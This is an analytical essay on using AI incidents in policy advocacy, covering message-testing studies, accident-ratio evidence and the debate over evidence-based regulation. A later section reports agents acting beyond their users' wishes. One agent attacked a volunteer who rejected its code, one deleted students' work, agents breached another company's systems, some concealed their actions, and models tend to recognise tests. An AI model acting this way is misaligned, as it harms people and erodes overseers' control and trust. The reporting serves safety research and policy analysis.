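*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that, compared with the control group, engagement rose by 34% with a story and 28% with expert information. The researchers measured engagement by clicks on links and sign-ups for a webinar, and they regard the two kinds of message as equally effective. The percentages are relative, so if 10 in 100 control offices had responded (a hypothetical rate), about 13 in 100 would have responded to either kind of message. Some of the stories were about competition with China, so the study did not test only incidents. Clicks and sign-ups are also weak evidence of how legislators will vote.

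Policymakers may respond better to a sender's own story than to somebody else's. *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers' engagement* (2024) reports five trials of emails about research on substance use. Policymakers clicked on the attached fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience of the problem or their own reasons for studying it. They opened, clicked on and replied to emails less often when the emails contained somebody else's story than when they contained no story.

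Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to federal and state policymakers who were already active on the subject, according to Penn State, which ran the trials. The evidence that telling somebody else's story did harm (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in 1,000 trials) is stronger than the evidence that sharing the sender's own experience helped (p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). These p-values don't measure the size of either effect.

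The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Schiff and Schiff compared a story with an email that had almost no content, whereas the Penn State team added a story to a fact sheet that was complete without it. Most advocates who argue from AI incidents tell other people's stories. If the finding on substance use also applies to AI, which is uncertain, they would do better to bring the person who was harmed, or an engineer who dealt with the incident, to tell the story.

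Local facts may matter more than format. Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, showed each of 331 local officials one of four briefs on zoning and health. One used stories, another presented risk data in simple terms, a third combined the two, and the last was a conventional brief. The officials did not rate any version significantly higher than the others. But with only about 80 people per version, the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. When asked what determines the issues they work on, 92% of the officials said data on their own area was important, and the same share said this about constituents' needs or opinions.

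A larger trial, *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed 6,509 state legislators about behavioural health in 2021. About 23% opened a first email that offered economic evidence and data from their own state, compared with 18.5% and 14.9% in two comparison groups. But only about 3% in each group clicked on a link, so the higher open rate did not lead to more of the research being read.

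### What moves the public?

Legislators also respond to voters, and tests on the public had different results. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk had the least, though the ranking alone does not show how large the differences were. The study predates the Hugging Face breach, so messages about loss of control might do better now.

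The paper offers three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate accelerating growth, and see no obvious connection between extinction and their own lives. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, builds on this work. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of over 10,000 people in five countries as showing that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Two of the paper's authors work at the foundation. Campaigners talked more about existential risk during that time, but the fall does not show that their message failed, because it may have other causes, such as people becoming used to chatbots.

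A long argument about extinction can still change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, and the study had no control group. It also measured belief, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would get people to act.

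A campaign that follows the message testing may still not get the law it wants, because voters who write to Congress about jobs and children are likely to get bills on those subjects. A legislator could satisfy them without doing anything about AI agents that break into other companies' systems.

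## Do today's harms tell us about the risks of advanced AI?

Most recorded AI harms are weak evidence about the risks of more advanced systems. The exceptions are incidents in which an AI agent takes significant steps that nobody asked for. These show that one of the behaviours that prompt warnings about loss of control already occurs in real use, but they do not show whether it could cause a catastrophe.

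Critics of arguing from incidents object that the cited harms are much smaller than the feared ones and have different causes. They also doubt that a law written to address the cited harms would reduce the larger risk, and some think it is dishonest to cite one harm while worrying about another.

### Different causes

The Arup fraud depended on criminals, whereas in a loss of control the AI system itself would act against people's wishes. A company can guard against this kind of fraud by phoning a colleague back before sending money, but that check would not stop an AI agent that ignored its operator.

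*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives this objection some support. Hoffmann sorted cases from the AIID by how the harm came about. In some, people did harm deliberately by building a system for that purpose, misusing an ordinary one or attacking one. Others were accidents, in which the AI made errors, its human supervisors failed, or a system worked as designed but did damage where it was used. As an example of the last kind, Starbucks used scheduling software that cut costs but left its staff with unpredictable hours. In a random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved errors, malfunctions or bias in the AI.

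Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is, since many of the harms came from simple, single-purpose systems. The report supports this with examples rather than a measured correlation, and it cannot cover abilities that no system has had yet. Even so, most of the incidents in the databases do not support special rules for the most powerful models.

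Present harms could also contribute to a catastrophe even if they don't resemble one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI may worsen other threats to humanity. As a hypothetical example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any video might respond badly to a pandemic. The paper describes possible mechanisms but leaves estimating their likelihood to later work.

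### Different scale

A small harm does not prove that a large one is coming, but the lack of a catastrophe so far is not much reassurance either, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose that AI catastrophes happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of a year with none is e^−λ. The highest rate that one quiet year leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the rate that would produce such a year only 5% of the time:

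e^−λ = 0.05, so λ = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

One year without a catastrophe is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about three a year. Ten such years would lower the upper limit to about 0.3 a year, or roughly one catastrophe every three years. Lowering it to one a century would take about 300 such years. These figures assume that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful when the technology changes every few months.

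*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example of false reassurance. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Taken alone, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28% per launch, since at that rate there is still about a 5% chance of nine successes in a row (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

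If small incidents arise separately from catastrophes, counting them does not tighten the upper limit on the catastrophe rate. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is e^−λ, where λ is the average number of catastrophes a year, whether chatbots made ten harmful errors last year or 10,000. Small incidents are more useful if they share causes with catastrophes, but we also need to know how often a small incident grows into a catastrophe. If one in 1,000 agent incidents became a catastrophe (an invented figure), 500 incidents a year would mean an average of one catastrophe every two years. If nobody knows the fraction, 500 incidents without a catastrophe show only that it is probably below 3 in 500. At 500 incidents a year, that gives a limit of three catastrophes a year, the same limit we would get from one year without a catastrophe if we ignored the small incidents.

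Safety engineers once thought they knew what fraction of workplace accidents cause major injuries. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, used more than 75,000 accident reports to propose that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. He concluded that a company that prevented minor accidents would also have fewer major ones. The idea, usually drawn as a triangle, shaped safety programmes for decades. If AI followed the same pattern, a legislator could estimate the risk of catastrophe by counting incidents.

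Heinrich's files are lost, so nobody can check his figures, and later researchers found very different ratios. British data from the mid-1990s showed 207 major injuries for each death, while a 1991 study of work in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl examined the oil and gas industry in 2010 and found that deaths had stopped falling even though minor accidents had dropped significantly. They argued that supervisors had concentrated on common, minor risks and neglected rare, serious ones.

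The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 is the best-known counterexample to the triangle. It killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). EHS Today, a trade magazine, reports that contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent record on personal injuries. The board found that BP had monitored the injury rate while serious problems developed in "process safety", the prevention of fires, explosions and large leaks.

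There had been warnings of another kind. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the board's finding that the refinery had already had many releases of hazardous material, and 23 deaths in 30 years. The managers did not lack information about small events, but they paid most attention to a type that had little to do with explosions. They also heard less than they should have because the refinery did not encourage people to report bad news, according to a summary of the findings in *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019).

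For someone worried about loss of control, deepfake frauds are like the injury rate at the Texas City refinery, which did not track the risk of an explosion. The frauds matter in their own right, but halving them would not make an uncontrollable system less likely. An agent that ignores its operator's limits is more like a leak at the refinery, because it is the kind of failure that could lead to the larger accident.

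### Laws that miss the larger risk

Mikhail Samin's forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that people campaigning for AI regulation should explain the extreme risk itself, simplifying where necessary, rather than rely on indirect arguments. They should treat a law's other benefits as a bonus. Suppose that legislators instead become worried about chatbots that users can trick into breaking their safety rules, or about models that help to make biological weapons, and pass laws on both. The companies spend heavily on fixing these problems and then go on training more powerful models. The advocate now has to explain that the main danger was something else, but officials and companies have already settled into the existing rules, and the legislators learn that their adviser had a different worry all along.

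Samin adds that an alarming example can persuade a government of the wrong thing, since officials who hear that AI can break into computer systems may decide to acquire that ability before their rivals do. Advocates also make mistakes when they write about subjects outside their own field. One campaign page predicted societal collapse from AI hacking in a way that Samin thought any cybersecurity expert would have rejected.

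Samin calls the post's reasoning "handwavy" and does not name a law that backfired in this way. One commenter replied that working on near-term policies gives advocates the contacts and experience they need to raise the extreme risk later. After talking to people who work in policy, Samin accepted that it might be fine to use other risks to get a meeting and then bring up the extreme one. According to a later note, the post no longer fully represents Samin's views.

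Samin's objection applies more to some laws than to others. A new criminal offence of deepfake fraud would not affect how a company tests its agents. But a duty to report incidents, or to let outsiders test a model before release, could reveal both ordinary faults and early signs of loss of control. An advocate who cites a small harm therefore has a stronger argument for a reporting law than for a new offence that they hope will lead to stricter laws.

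Advocates can answer the complaint about candour more simply, by mentioning the larger worry in the same conversation. ControlAI's briefers do this from the start and have still won many supporters. Hiding the worry is misleading, and it is also risky because a legislator who finds out later has reason to doubt everything else the advocate said.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that advocates should talk about present harms and much less about extinction. Janet Haven, executive director of the research institute Data & Society, made this argument to a forum convened by Senator Chuck Schumer in December 2023. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), Haven accepted that a doomsday scenario was a possible risk but said that no real-world evidence justified making it Congress's main concern. Haven called such claims "unprovable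 and unfalsifiable" and said they should not distract Congress from harms such as biased medical treatment and wrongful arrests. Haven contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, whose effects on people and societies were clear when politicians acted to stop their spread.

Haven also argued that laws on present harms would help with future ones. Rules on testing, transparency and reporting would help regulators spot new dangers, and a right to refuse an unsafe system would apply to any kind of AI. This is a good reply to Samin when the law has those features.

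Her argument about evidence is weaker. Much of what the world knew about nuclear war came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a government that waited for equivalent evidence about AI would get it only after a catastrophe. Part of the statement is also out of date, because it described a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure as a thought experiment. In the Hugging Face breach, AI agents entered another company's systems without permission, though the breach did not involve critical infrastructure.

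In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risk, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI is of bringing about various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated all three.

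In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, catastrophe ratings rose by a similar amount (0.25 points), while immediate harm ratings did not clearly change. Participants in that experiment thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

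One result does suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the rating was instead 0.11 points higher, and the published figures imply a plausible range from about 0.2 points lower to about 0.4 points higher. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

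These experiments measured how concerned people were after reading a few headlines, whereas Haven was worried about Congress, which has limited time for hearings and bills. A member can care about both kinds of risk and still have time for only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, likewise notes that the experiments do not settle the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

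It is also hard to show that talk of extinction caused any shift in attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk fuelled hype and investment, and offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT increased interest in AI, and the resulting rush to develop it made more people worry about extinction.

### Incidents that do bear on advanced AI

The most relevant incidents are those in which an AI agent pursues something its user did not want, especially if it hides what it is doing. Researchers call the combination "scheming", and most of the evidence for it comes from staged tests. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases in ordinary use. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project.

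They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 in which people complained about an AI's behaviour and attached a screenshot or a link to the conversation. They then narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
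| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 means there is clear evidence of troubling behaviour and an ordinary mistake is the less likely explanation, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts themselves. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with their joint verdict slightly more than they had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the complaints were about Claude models, so it would have been useful to have another developer's model check the final count.

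Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, almost a fivefold increase. Posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion of the subject does not fully explain the trend. But several new agents came out during those months, and the study has no figures for how many people used them. It therefore cannot show whether a typical agent became more likely to misbehave.

The figure of 698 is also easy to misuse. It covers "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes agents that disobeyed openly, and 516 of the incidents received the minimum score. None scored 9 and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a popular free tool for drawing charts, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected the code. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no explicit request for anything like this.

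Most of the harm was minor or reversible, with exceptions such as an agent that deleted a system holding two and a half years of students' work. But the researchers concede that the worst cases may have been mistakes rather than scheming. Screenshots can also be fake, and X's users are more technical than the general public. Reporting bias also leads to undercounting, since a company whose agent misbehaves in private has little reason to post about it. The AIID had only a small fraction of these incidents.

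Whether an AI system caused harm by mistake or deliberately matters for predicting what more advanced systems will do. If an agent deleted files because it misread an instruction, a more capable model may make that mistake less often, but if it knowingly disobeyed, a more capable model may do more damage. Outsiders can seldom tell which happened. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that public reports usually lack the agent's activity logs and written reasoning. They propose that investigators use these records to check for faults in training and design, problems in the agent's tools or surroundings, and errors in how it understood the task. Even a developer may struggle to identify the cause of an incident. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis.

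Despite these weaknesses, the study undermines the claim that agents disobey only when researchers set a trap for them. Anthropic's disclosures and the Hugging Face breach are better documented and support the same conclusion, although both companies were running tests when some of those events began. Together these cases show that agents sometimes take several steps towards a goal nobody gave them, and that some conceal what they did. An AI would have to do both, among other things, for people to lose control of it.

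It would also have to keep people from stopping it, and the incidents are much weaker evidence that it could. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They used evidence published before December 2025, so they could not consider the breach. They also found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Tests may therefore miss dangerous abilities, which makes incidents in real use more valuable as evidence.

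### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that waiting could even make a risk impossible to reduce, for instance if AI suddenly became much more capable.

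Casper and colleagues think the dilemma is less severe for some laws than for others. They distinguish rules on what developers may do with AI from rules on how they do it. Food law, for example, bans some ingredients and also requires nutrition labels. Uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to adopt the second kind of rule sooner, because such rules produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 measures that governments could take without first agreeing on which risks are real, including registers of advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. By February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15, a government AI institute.

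The paper also argues that existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, employ or fund many of the researchers, and benefit from delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more proof to postpone regulation for years. That history is a reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more evidence, but it does not show that such requests are always wrong.

People who want policy tied to evidence also have a serious case. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe mean little because there is no past data to calibrate them. The zero-event calculation partly supports them, since a limit of three catastrophes a year is too loose to guide anyone. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they know what risks AI adds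 to those of ordinary software. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress made a similar argument against SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. They said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers defended a more moderate version of this view in a 2024 article. They asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and they too supported incident reporting. Casper and colleagues complain that the article's proposals are vague and that five of its authors had company ties it did not list. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also takes an evidence-based approach while accepting that waiting has dangers.

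The two camps are therefore closer on reporting and testing than their titles suggest. They disagree more about costly measures, such as licences or a power to shut models down, and about how expensive the supposedly light rules would be. Casper and colleagues consider the burden small because leading companies have already promised to do much of this work, though a smaller developer without a compliance department might disagree. Bommasani's group proposed a blueprint that would match policies to different conditions, which could include the kinds of incident that would justify stricter rules. If legislators agreed on those kinds of incident before the next serious one, they would have less to resolve afterwards.
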